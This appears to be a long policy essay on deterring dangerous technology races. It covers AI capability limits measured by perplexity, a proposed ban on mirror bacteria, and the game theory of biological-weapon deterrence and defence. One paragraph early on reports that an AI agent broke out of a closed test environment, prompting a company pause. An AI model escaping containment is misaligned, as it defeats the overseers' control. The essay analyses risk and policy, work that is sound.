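
Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. They then lower the rewards for racing to reflect its dangers and doubt that the winner could dominate the world. The table shows how well one state does.

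| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races (original values) | 4 | 2 |
| Races (revised values) | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But racing still never does worse than holding back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

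A small penalty could change this. If a state sees a 10% chance that its rival will race, it gains 1.1 on average by racing with the original values but only 0.1 with the revised ones, and a penalty of 0.2 for breaking an agreement would outweigh that smaller gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the comparison shows why beliefs about the prize matter so much. Governments that expect the winner to rule the world may need to threaten to bomb each other, while more sceptical ones might be content with inspections and sanctions.

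In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this sort in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

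OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin reports that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, the company paused work on its strongest models for a while, "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop temporarily without being threatened with attack, but also why it might not want to stop alone.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training; lower scores are better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the logarithm of OpenAI's score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next pieces of text a model is choosing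 among, and if these are natural logarithms, it fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Such a score could provide the numerical line that MIRI says MAIM lacks. It also improves on counting chips because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. A researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but is not sure that perplexity is the right measure.

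Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding successful results. Companies could obey the limit while putting more effort into that stage, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

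The figures from Kaplan's post support this objection. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same log perplexity (about 0.904), but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broader index of capability and o1 scored 142.5. Their abilities diverged after the training stage that perplexity measures. A limit would therefore also have to cover later training, perhaps by combining perplexity with tests of the finished model.

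Compliance would also be hard to check, because each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so one company's 0.76 is not comparable with another's. A developer's own score would also do little to reassure a foreign government that was deciding whether to sabotage the project. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Constantin says Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also appeal mainly to other companies, although Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for standards that countries would share.

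## The case for renouncing the technology before anyone has it

Limits on AI are hard to agree on because governments and companies want what the next model may be able to do, but hardly anyone wants mirror bacteria. Several scientists who once hoped to make them now say nobody should, and want governments to renounce them before they exist. If every country did so and kept its word, there would be no mirror weapons to deter and no secret projects to sabotage.

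### Molecules with a handedness

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which have the same parts in the same order but differ as a left hand differs from a right. Louis Pasteur discovered this in the late 1840s, when he sorted the crystals of a substance from wine-making into two kinds under a microscope. The difference can matter a great deal to a living body. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one form and of caraway in the other.

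All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can now make mirror images of many of these molecules, and some may become useful drugs because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such mirror molecules. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium will exist only if people make one.

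A mirror bacterium on its own should work just like an ordinary one. The danger comes from its contact with other life, which *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) examines. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. But immune defences depend heavily on molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked.

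Mirror organisms would not need a toxin to kill. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and one of the paper's 38 authors, compares them to the mucus that suffocates people with cystic fibrosis by filling their lungs. They might not need to adapt to a particular host either, because they would be equally foreign to people, insects and trees.

Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the tiny organisms that eat bacteria might swallow them but be unable to digest them. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most antibiotics fit only targets of the usual handedness, so only a few might work against mirror bacteria.

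### What the 2024 paper concluded

The authors worked in nine countries, and some had wanted to build a mirror cell. In 2019 Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was on a team that won about $4 million in grants to build one. Most of the group at first doubted that the risk was serious. By December 2024, when they published the paper and a 299-page technical report, they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

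The technical report goes further. In a passage quoted on the news site The Debrief, it describes such a spread as plausible, "even likely", if the bacteria are robust enough. The first mirror bacterium might fall well short of that and barely survive in its dish, but the group expected that later versions could be hardier.

Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on something found only in a laboratory, but the group warned that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard and that another laboratory could repeat the work without it. The group therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It supported continued work on separate mirror molecules.

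Researchers would give up little by stopping if mirror bacteria have no important use. They once thought of the bacteria as factories for mirror drugs, but according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), better chemical methods have made that unnecessary. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the authors, told the magazine that the other motive is simply the challenge of making them.

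There should be time to decide whether to renounce mirror life. The *Science* paper put it at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

### The scientists who doubt the danger

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks that mirror bacteria would do badly in the wild because they could not use much of the food that other organisms eat and would face fierce competition from bacteria that could. He told Zadeh that the people calling for a halt have not taken this seriously enough.

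Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the paper, replies that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough to live on. Mirror bacteria would grow slowly, but with few predators they might die even more slowly. If one divided only once every ten days and nothing killed its descendants, there would be almost 100 billion of them after a year. If they died faster than they divided, the population would disappear, just as an epidemic does when R0 is below 1. Ellington and Oehm disagree about whether mirror bacteria would divide faster than they died, and nobody can measure either rate in the wild without first making the organism.

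Other doubts are medical. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that Dr. Perrin thought the technical report contained too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a bacterium to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors already have. The WHO's account of antibiotics weakens the last point. The first is harder to dismiss, because experiments on separate mirror proteins are weak evidence of how a body would react to a whole living cell. Scientists could learn more by testing other mirror molecules, as the *Science* paper suggested.

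Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who served on a US commission on biotechnology and security, calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that draws attention away from biological threats people can already measure. He also fears that specialists who raise such alarms will lose the public's trust. Zadeh also notes that Coefficient Giving, a funder of the group behind the warning, has ties to a movement that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. Those ties may help explain why mirror life got attention, but they don't affect whether the biology is right.

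Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis behind the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. Oehm says nobody has found a mistake in it, though the authors had hoped somebody would.

The doubters give good reasons to think a catastrophe less likely than the authors fear, but little reason to make the bacteria. If mirror bacteria were worth 1 unit to the world and their spread would do 100,000 units of harm, even a one-in-100,000 chance of spread would cancel out the benefit. The doubters make a stronger case when they ask what else a ban would stop. Ellington points out that nobody would have wanted to halt work on the transistor because of what social media might one day do to young people. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has warned against hasty bans while so much is unknown. Zhu has spent a decade working towards a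 mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. It could speed up the search for new drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

### Why advocates want to act so early

In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) compare the present with January 1946, when six governments had just resolved that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. Those governments were already late, because the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and many countries wanted to keep the option of having their own. The treaties signed over the next 25 years slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it.

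Cuéllar and colleagues see two differences between mirror bacteria and nuclear weapons. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and nobody has found much use for them, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. Both differences favour an early ban, but the second matters more, because if mirror bacteria promised a great advantage, an early warning might prompt governments to start developing them.

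Mirror bacteria are expected to take ten years or more to create, but by one estimate a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites a less alarming comparison from the technical report, that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Many governments and some companies could afford either sum, but a small terrorist group could not.

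The cost gives respectable laboratories unusual influence. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the basic research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them." The scientist wants to halt legitimate research well short of a mirror organism, even if that means losing some useful discoveries.

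Kalra, Crawford and colleagues set out a fuller plan in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026). They argue that prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism. Governments often let a technology develop and write rules as problems appear, but with mirror life there may be few warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

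Advocates of renunciation do not assume the danger will deter everyone. Some people may not believe the warnings, and others may trust their own safeguards. A government might also think it could use mirror bacteria as a weapon and still control them. This last mistake is the most worrying for deterrence because a government that makes it would not fear blowback.

Much of the strategy aims to avoid a race. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers from the beginning. They think secrecy would fail, since the materials and skills exist around the world, and would make rivals suspicious. An agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also say the United States should promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so. This makes sense if having the weapon is worth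 nothing, though it would be strange advice in most arms races.

### When a ban enforces itself

Suppose that two states are each deciding whether to build mirror bacteria. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state loses 1 unit by building them, and each project has a 10% chance of an escape. If there is an escape, each state loses 100 units, and a second escape adds no further harm. If only one state has mirror bacteria, it gains 30 units and its rival loses 30. The table shows the average result for one of the states.

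| If a sole holder gains 30 | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state renounces | 0 | −40 |
| This state builds | 19 | −20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the AI race with its original values. Both states know exactly how dangerous the bacteria are, but they still build them and end up at −20, although they could have had 0 if neither had built them. A treaty would leave each side tempted to cheat and afraid that the other already had.

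Now suppose that a sole holder gains nothing, while the costs and the risk of escape stay the same.

| If a sole holder gains nothing | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state renounces | 0 | −10 |
| This state builds | −11 | −20 |

Each state now does better by renouncing, whether its rival renounces or builds, so neither has a reason to cheat. If one state caught the other building, copying it would only make things worse, because a second project would add another source of escapes. This is the best argument for RAND's advice that the United States should hold back regardless of what others do. Curran and Eyal make a similar argument against matching a rival's stock of pandemic pathogens.

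The ban enforces itself only if both states believe the payoffs in the second table. With these numbers, a state will want to build once it expects to gain more than 11 from being the only holder. If it sees a 40% chance that somebody could control the bacteria and gain 30 from them, the expected gain is 12, which is just enough. A secret project could create that suspicion by itself, since a rival may wonder what the scientists have found. Even defensive work could, and Adamala and colleagues want any research on countermeasures to be open and international.

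The second table has another weakness. A state that renounces mirror bacteria still loses 10 if its rival builds them. Suppose 20 governments and companies could make mirror bacteria, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that at least one will try is about 33%. Those who understood the danger would obey the ban without enforcement, but somebody would still have to find the others.

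### Volpe's dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask why states manage to limit some weapons and not others when nearly all weapons rely on technology with peaceful uses. They think the answer depends largely on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to tell them apart. If the technology is widespread, inspectors will also learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty, such as military weaknesses and trade secrets. States can often cope with one of these problems. A state can hide a weapons programme in its nuclear plants, for example, but governments have accepted intrusive inspections because the plants are few and fairly separate from everything else. When both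 problems occur, the technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where almost any inspection strict enough to work would reveal too much.

Space technology moved into the dead zone over time. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the 1980s armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

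Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

Mirror bacteria seem to belong there too. The laboratories that could make them would look much like laboratories developing medicines, and drug companies would not want foreign inspectors studying their methods.

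### Whether a useless weapon needs less inspection

Supporters of a ban can reply that inspections exist to catch cheats, and few people will cheat to get something useless. In the first table, a state that secretly built mirror bacteria while its rival kept the treaty would gain 19. If the penalty for getting caught were 50, inspectors would need more than a 38% chance of catching the state to deter it. If the advantage of being the only holder were 12 instead of 30, the state would gain only 1 by cheating, and a chance above 2% would be enough. With no advantage, the state would gain nothing by cheating, and deterring it would require no inspectors.

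Compliance with a complete ban would also be simpler to judge. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an inspector who found a dangerous germ might have to work out whether its owners wanted a weapon or a vaccine. Under a complete ban, having a mirror bacterium would be a violation whatever its owners intended, though the bacterium would still be hard to find.

Mirror biology is also a tiny part of synthetic biology, as Cuéllar and colleagues point out. For now it may have more in common with nuclear technology than with the rest of biotechnology, because it is hard to interpret from outside but confined to a few laboratories. Zadeh describes work on mirror drugs, enzymes that digest plastic and mirror DNA for storing data. If these succeed, the tools will spread through industry and mirror biology could enter the dead zone, as satellites did. This is a practical reason to agree on inspections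 soon, even though a mirror organism may be decades away.

The historical cases are inconclusive. States badly wanted cyber weapons, drones and satellites, so talks might have failed even with perfect inspections. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors affect agreements and try to isolate the effect of the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest example of a ban on a useless weapon, since Nixon had cited the uncontrollable effects of germ weapons when he renounced them. Governments signed it without inspections, which is consistent with the reply, but the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme after signing.

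The reply therefore works for governments that really think mirror bacteria are useless, but a signature doesn't prove that a government thinks so. Some checking would still be necessary, though probably much less than for a weapon that everyone wanted. It could focus on the few materials that a mirror organism would require but most other research would not. Adamala and colleagues suggest that governments consider monitoring sales of some of these materials.

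### Red lines and advice by December 2026

Supporters of a ban still have to decide which research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Glass thinks a working mirror ribosome would shorten the ten-to-thirty-year estimate, while Zhu wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away from making one. Stopping earlier gives more warning but blocks more useful research. MIRI faced the same trade-off when it proposed limiting AI chips.

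International organisations have so far mostly given advice. In February 2026, the WHO published questions and answers on mirror life, warning that it could cause catastrophic harm. The WHO directed governments to existing guidance on risky research but didn't impose a ban. Zadeh reports that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

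Funders have more direct power, and American, Chinese and European public agencies once paid for work towards mirror life. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to promise not to pay for attempts to create it, because a researcher turned down by one funder can apply to another.

In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say governments should lead in explaining the danger, with careful analogies and answers ready for likely objections. Kalra and colleagues, also at RAND, recommend starting on laws, treaties and diplomacy at the same time, since all of them take years.

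Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks funders and scientific journals should enforce a halt, because researchers can't build careers without money and publications. But she doubts that researchers always respect a moratorium. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year ban on certain experiments with potential pandemic pathogens, and a batch of papers soon appeared. It looked to her as if the work had continued during the ban. Those scientists had wanted to do the banned experiments, whereas few scientists now say they want to make a mirror bacterium. Some do want to make a mirror ribosome, so a ban on that would be harder to enforce.

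## Whether one side can protect itself

A ban on mirror bacteria looks workable largely because no country expects to survive their release better than its rivals would. Curran and Eyal make a similar assumption about the worst pandemic pathogens. But shared vulnerability restrains states only as long as none of them can protect itself. A state that could shelter its own people would have much less to fear from releasing a pathogen, which would make it more dangerous to its rivals.

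The table below uses the earlier inequality, B < pC + S, to compare two cases. The first row repeats the contagious pathogen from the earlier table, and the second describes an attacker that has protected itself and expects to be hard to trace.

| Case | B | p | C | S | Total restraint (pC + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Protected attacker | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 6 |

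The protected attacker expects to gain 10 and lose 6, so it attacks. Neither being protected nor being hard to trace would be enough by itself. An attacker that was hard to trace but still exposed to the disease would expect to lose 55, and one that was protected but as easy to trace as before would expect to lose 31. Protection is dangerous because it leaves punishment as almost the only restraint, and with these numbers punishment no longer deters an attack once the chance of being caught falls below 9%.

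### A vaccine for the attacker

The obvious way to lower S is a vaccine. Curran and Eyal imagine a state that develops one against its own pathogen, gives it to the whole population and finds that it works in 97% of cases. The other 3% of citizens and leaders could still die, which is 3 million people in a country of 100 million. The pathogen would also kill people in friendly countries and trading partners. Curran and Eyal think these losses may be unacceptable to the state even if the attack would cripple an enemy.

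Their 3% figure assumes a pathogen that would infect and kill nearly everyone without protection. If it killed one in ten of them instead, about 0.3% of the population would die despite the same vaccine, roughly the share of Americans who died in the Second World War. Governments have accepted losses on that scale before, so the argument is weaker for pathogens that are severe but short of this worst case.

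It also depends on what the state stands to lose by holding back. Suppose that blowback without a vaccine would be S₀ and that the vaccine prevents a share v of it. The attacker goes ahead when

(1 − v)S₀ < B − pC

With a gain of 10 and an expected punishment of 5, the right-hand side is 5. A vaccine then removes the restraint if it is more than 90% effective when S₀ is 50, or more than 99.5% effective when S₀ is 1,000. But if the state faces annihilation and believes that a release would save it, its gain B might also be 1,000, and almost any vaccine would remove the restraint. Curran and Eyal make an exception for a state facing genocide, and they also accept that a vaccine that left only a fraction of a percent seriously ill could make an attack attractive in a less desperate war. They conclude that, beyond some level of efficacy, vaccines have "dual-use potential" because they make their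 owner both safer and freer to attack.

Curran and Eyal doubt that any state could covertly develop such a vaccine, be nearly certain that it worked and distribute it to everyone. The government could not test the vaccine in a real epidemic before starting one. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that the vaccine works as hoped and a 20% chance that the pathogen mutates and escapes it completely. With the deadliest pathogen, the expected share of the population killed rises from 3% to about 22%, and almost all of that 22% comes from the chance that the vaccine fails.

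A mass vaccination campaign would also be strong evidence of guilt, because investigators would suspect a country that had immunised its people against a disease nobody else had heard of. Vaccination would therefore lower S but raise p, so the combination in the second row of the table is harder to reach than either value alone. A state might vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers to keep the secret, but this would weaken deterrence only for a government willing to lose most of its civilians, and few governments are.

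### Islands, wealth and long shutdowns

Other advantages would attract less suspicion because countries have them for ordinary reasons. Curran and Eyal mention rich countries with better hospitals, equipment that sterilises indoor air and advanced protective clothing. They also mention islands that need little contact with the outside world, and governments with the money and political power to keep a country closed for a very long time.

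These advantages offer only partial protection. Most islands import fuel, medicines or food, and a shutdown has to last until the disease has stopped spreading elsewhere or a vaccine is ready. A government that closed its borders before anyone had noticed an outbreak would also draw attention to itself, but if it waited for the news, the disease might already have arrived.

A pathogen that harmed only one population would give its owner the greatest advantage. People have worried about this since the Human Genome Project began, and some claimed without evidence that Covid-19 was designed to spare Chinese people. Curran and Eyal doubt that anyone will make such a pathogen soon. Most large populations are also mixed, and many of their members have relatives in the country that might want to attack them.

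### Making an attack pointless

The potential victim can also have protection, which reduces B, the gain from attacking. This is deterrence by denial, and many specialists think it suits disease much better than nuclear weapons. Siegmann argues that nothing can remedy a nuclear attack, whereas early detection, protective equipment and quickly developed medicines can contain an outbreak. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond nuclear deterrence* adds that greater resistance can make an adversary less interested in attacking even if nobody could trace the attack.

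*A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) gives the fullest version of deterrence by denial. Parthemore and Weber, who had both worked on biological defence at the Pentagon, want to use genetic sequencing for early warning, including sequencing of waste water around cities and military bases, and then respond with rapid tests, protective gear and vaccines. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Korea developed a test in two weeks, and one American vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in little more than a month. Vaccine discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months, compared with the usual ten years or more.

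Eleven months is fast for a vaccine, but if each generation of cases takes five days, a disease can pass through more than 60 generations in that time. Until a vaccine is ready, the defender has to rely on clean air, masks and isolation, and small differences in how well these work can determine whether the outbreak grows or dies out. Suppose that each case would normally cause three more. If the defences prevent 60% of infections, each case causes 1.2 more and the outbreak keeps growing. If they prevent 70%, each case causes 0.9 more and the outbreak dies out after about ten cases for every person originally infected.

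The attacker also has to know about the defences. Between 2011 and 2015, the United States and South Korea held exercises called Able Response to prepare for a North Korean biological attack. Parthemore and Weber say the exercises were meant partly to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile, but they offer no evidence that the exercises had this effect.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to recovery in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. They argue that denial and punishment are no longer enough, because AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving more people dangerous abilities and attackers may be hard to identify. They want a country to recover so quickly that an attack brings no lasting advantage. Their proposals include a national monitoring system, companies on standby to make medical supplies, and prototype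 vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause epidemics.

Much of this is denial, since denying an attacker its aim usually includes limiting the damage. The emphasis on recovery is still useful because an attacker may be able to kill many people without gaining much, and B measures the gain. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also say that attackers have the advantage in biology, because germs copy themselves while defence is expensive, divided among many organisations and usually late. If they are right, better defences might save many lives without convincing a determined attacker that an attack would fail.

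### How SARS was contained

The response to SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, gives some idea of what defence can do without a vaccine. The disease began to spread along international air routes in late February 2003. By 5 July, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003), health workers had broken every known chain of transmission. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths.

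To contain SARS in 2003, health workers mainly found and isolated the sick, quarantined their contacts and tightened precautions in hospitals. They succeeded partly because of how the disease spread. Bell (2004), in *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, reports that nobody observed patients spreading it before they had symptoms, and that patients seemed to be most infectious in the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital.

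Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a formula. If health workers isolate a share ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, and a share θ of infections happens before symptoms or without any, each case causes on average

R = R0(1 − ε + εθ)

new cases. The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. The table uses round figures chosen to fit the ranges that Fraser and colleagues give. The R0 for pandemic influenza is only an illustration, because they could put an upper limit on it but no lower one.

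| Disease | R0 | Infections before symptoms (θ) | New cases per case with 90% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 10% | 0.57 |
| Smallpox | 6 | 10% | 1.14 |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 40% | 1.38 |

Isolating sick people is enough to stop SARS. Stopping smallpox also requires tracing and quarantining contacts, which Fraser and colleagues expect would be enough. They predict influenza would be very hard to control even with both measures, and Bell thinks such measures would only "buy time" against it. According to *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, Covid-19 was harder to control than SARS because people could spread it before they felt ill.

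Even SARS was a close call. If health workers isolate 75% of patients instead of 90%, R rises to 0.98 and the outbreak barely shrinks. At 60%, R is 1.38 and the outbreak grows. Taiwan had 23 probable cases in its first month, but then one hospital let its precautions lapse and the virus spread through the wards and into the community. By July Taiwan had reported 674 cases, though officials later removed almost half of them from the count. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on infectious diseases, said that the last chain of transmission had broken "just in time", because hospitals at every major outbreak site were close to their limits.

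Countries can therefore differ in how well they control the same disease. With the figures above, it would die out in a country that isolated 90% of patients and spread in one that isolated 60%. A government with excellent health services might see this as an advantage over a weaker enemy. The difference matters most for diseases of intermediate difficulty, because both countries would probably control a disease much easier to contain than SARS, and neither would control one like influenza.

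The 2003 SARS outbreak suggests that a country would struggle to protect itself at its border. Bell reports that thermal scanners checked more than 35 million arriving travellers in Canada, China and Singapore without finding a single case. Quarantine worked better in Taiwan, where doctors diagnosed probable or suspected SARS in 21 of 80,813 quarantined arrivals from affected areas. Scanners had missed all 21. To keep a pathogen out, an island would have to quarantine everyone who arrived, and probably keep doing so for many months.

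### When defences invite an attack

In *Two Competing Bioweapons Nonproliferation Policies*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2024) accepts that countries should prepare for outbreaks but objects to calling this deterrence. She thinks that convincing attackers they would fail requires quick detection, a health system that can endure a long emergency, a drug industry that can adapt to a new germ, a well-coordinated government and a cooperative public. Covid-19 showed that the United States lacked most of these. Missile defence depends mainly on the armed forces, but a defence against disease can fail because a state governor ignores health advice or millions of people refuse a vaccine.

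Some weaknesses in America's biodefences are easy for an enemy to see. BioWatch, a network of sensors set up after the attacks of September 2001, was still producing false alarms two decades later, and workers had to remove its filters by hand and take them to a laboratory. In 2024 officials said that manufacturers could make 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days. At two doses per person, that would protect 62.5 million people, less than a fifth of the population. These visible weaknesses explain the warning that boasts of readiness could encourage weapons programmes.

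Defensive work can also look like preparation for an attack. During the Second World War, the United States started a biological weapons programme partly because it believed Germany had one, although Hitler had banned such weapons. Rivals could misread American defences in the same way, especially if the Pentagon ran them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would give the work to a civilian health agency. She called the biological defence efforts that followed the 2001 attacks "more persuasive than dissuasive" in the abstract of an earlier article, reproduced in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*.

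Parthemore and Weber accept part of this criticism. They say denial will be credible only when Americans and their leaders are united against biological threats, and they complain that the Biden administration's first defence budget cut the Pentagon's main programme for working with foreign partners on those threats by nearly 45%. They still want the Pentagon to announce deterrence as its aim. Building the defences first and using exercises to show how well they work would be safer. An empty claim of readiness would gain little, because rivals that watched the response to Covid-19 can judge whether it is true.

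### Shared protection and secret protection

Defence can make an attack more or less likely, depending on who has it. In the next table, the expected punishment stays at 5. Protecting the target reduces the attacker's gain from 10 to 1, and protecting the attacker reduces blowback from 50 to 1.

| Who has protection | Gain (B) | Blowback (S) | Punishment (pC) | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
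| Neither side | 10 | 50 | 5 | −45 |
| Target only | 1 | 50 | 5 | −54 |
| Attacker only | 10 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

Releasing a disease benefits an attacker only when the attacker alone has protection. If both sides have protection, neither has much to fear from the disease or much to gain by releasing it. Attacks are deterred by a smaller margin than when neither side is protected, because a disease that spread back to the attacker would do it little harm. But far fewer people would die if deterrence failed or the disease arose naturally.

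Moving from the first row to the last can be dangerous. If one state protects itself first, its rivals are in the third row until they catch up, and they may suspect that it planned this. A vaccine against a secret pathogen is the worst case, because it protects against one disease that only its maker expects. Clean air, good masks and sequencing work against many diseases, including natural ones, so a state has an honest reason to want them and other states can copy them.

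The 1972 limits on missile defences dealt with a similar problem, but states can solve it better for disease by sharing their defences. A state can give its rival a vaccine recipe or an air filter design without losing any of its own protection, and it becomes safer if fewer people abroad fall ill. Governments therefore have little reason to limit these defences as long as they share them. Hikawa (2024), in *Synergistic Effects of Deterrence by Denial and Safeguards*, makes a related connection by treating denial partly as protection for states that keep the Biological Weapons Convention.

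However, publishing a design does not get filters installed in schools, and many countries could not afford them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend helping other countries build up their defences and talking with China about shared biological risks. But they also want deterrence to rest on "persistent advantage", and much of their plan is about keeping the United States ahead in biotechnology. A rival could reasonably ask whether the United States would still be as afraid of starting an epidemic if it could recover from one much faster than anyone else. American leaders may have no intention of starting one, but the rival would have to judge by what it could see.

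### Countermeasures against mirror bacteria

Medicines might protect some people from mirror bacteria. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* describes experiments that did not require making the bacteria. An ordinary antibiotic should affect a mirror bacterium just as its mirror version affects an ordinary one, so the researchers tested mirror versions of four antibiotics on ordinary bacteria. The mirror versions had almost no effect, which suggests that the ordinary drugs would fail against mirror bacteria. The mirror drugs should work against mirror bacteria, and mice tolerated them well in short-term tests. Mice also produced antibodies against three mirror-image protein fragments, a first step towards a vaccine.

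None of this would protect forests, farm animals or crops. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror phages (mirror-image versions of the viruses that infect bacteria). They thought these measures were very unlikely to stop mirror bacteria from spreading around the world, mainly because nobody could deploy them widely enough while the bacteria kept evolving. At best, the measures might give limited or local protection.

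Mirror phages would have the advantage that they also multiply by themselves, but a virus that lives on bacteria runs short of hosts as the bacteria become rare, so it tends to leave some alive. The technical report behind the *Science* paper, as quoted in The Debrief, says that phages could lower the maximum number of mirror bacteria but had "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm. A comment on *Mirror phages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that phages might reduce the bacteria substantially, but agrees that they could not eradicate the bacteria or keep them out of a new area.

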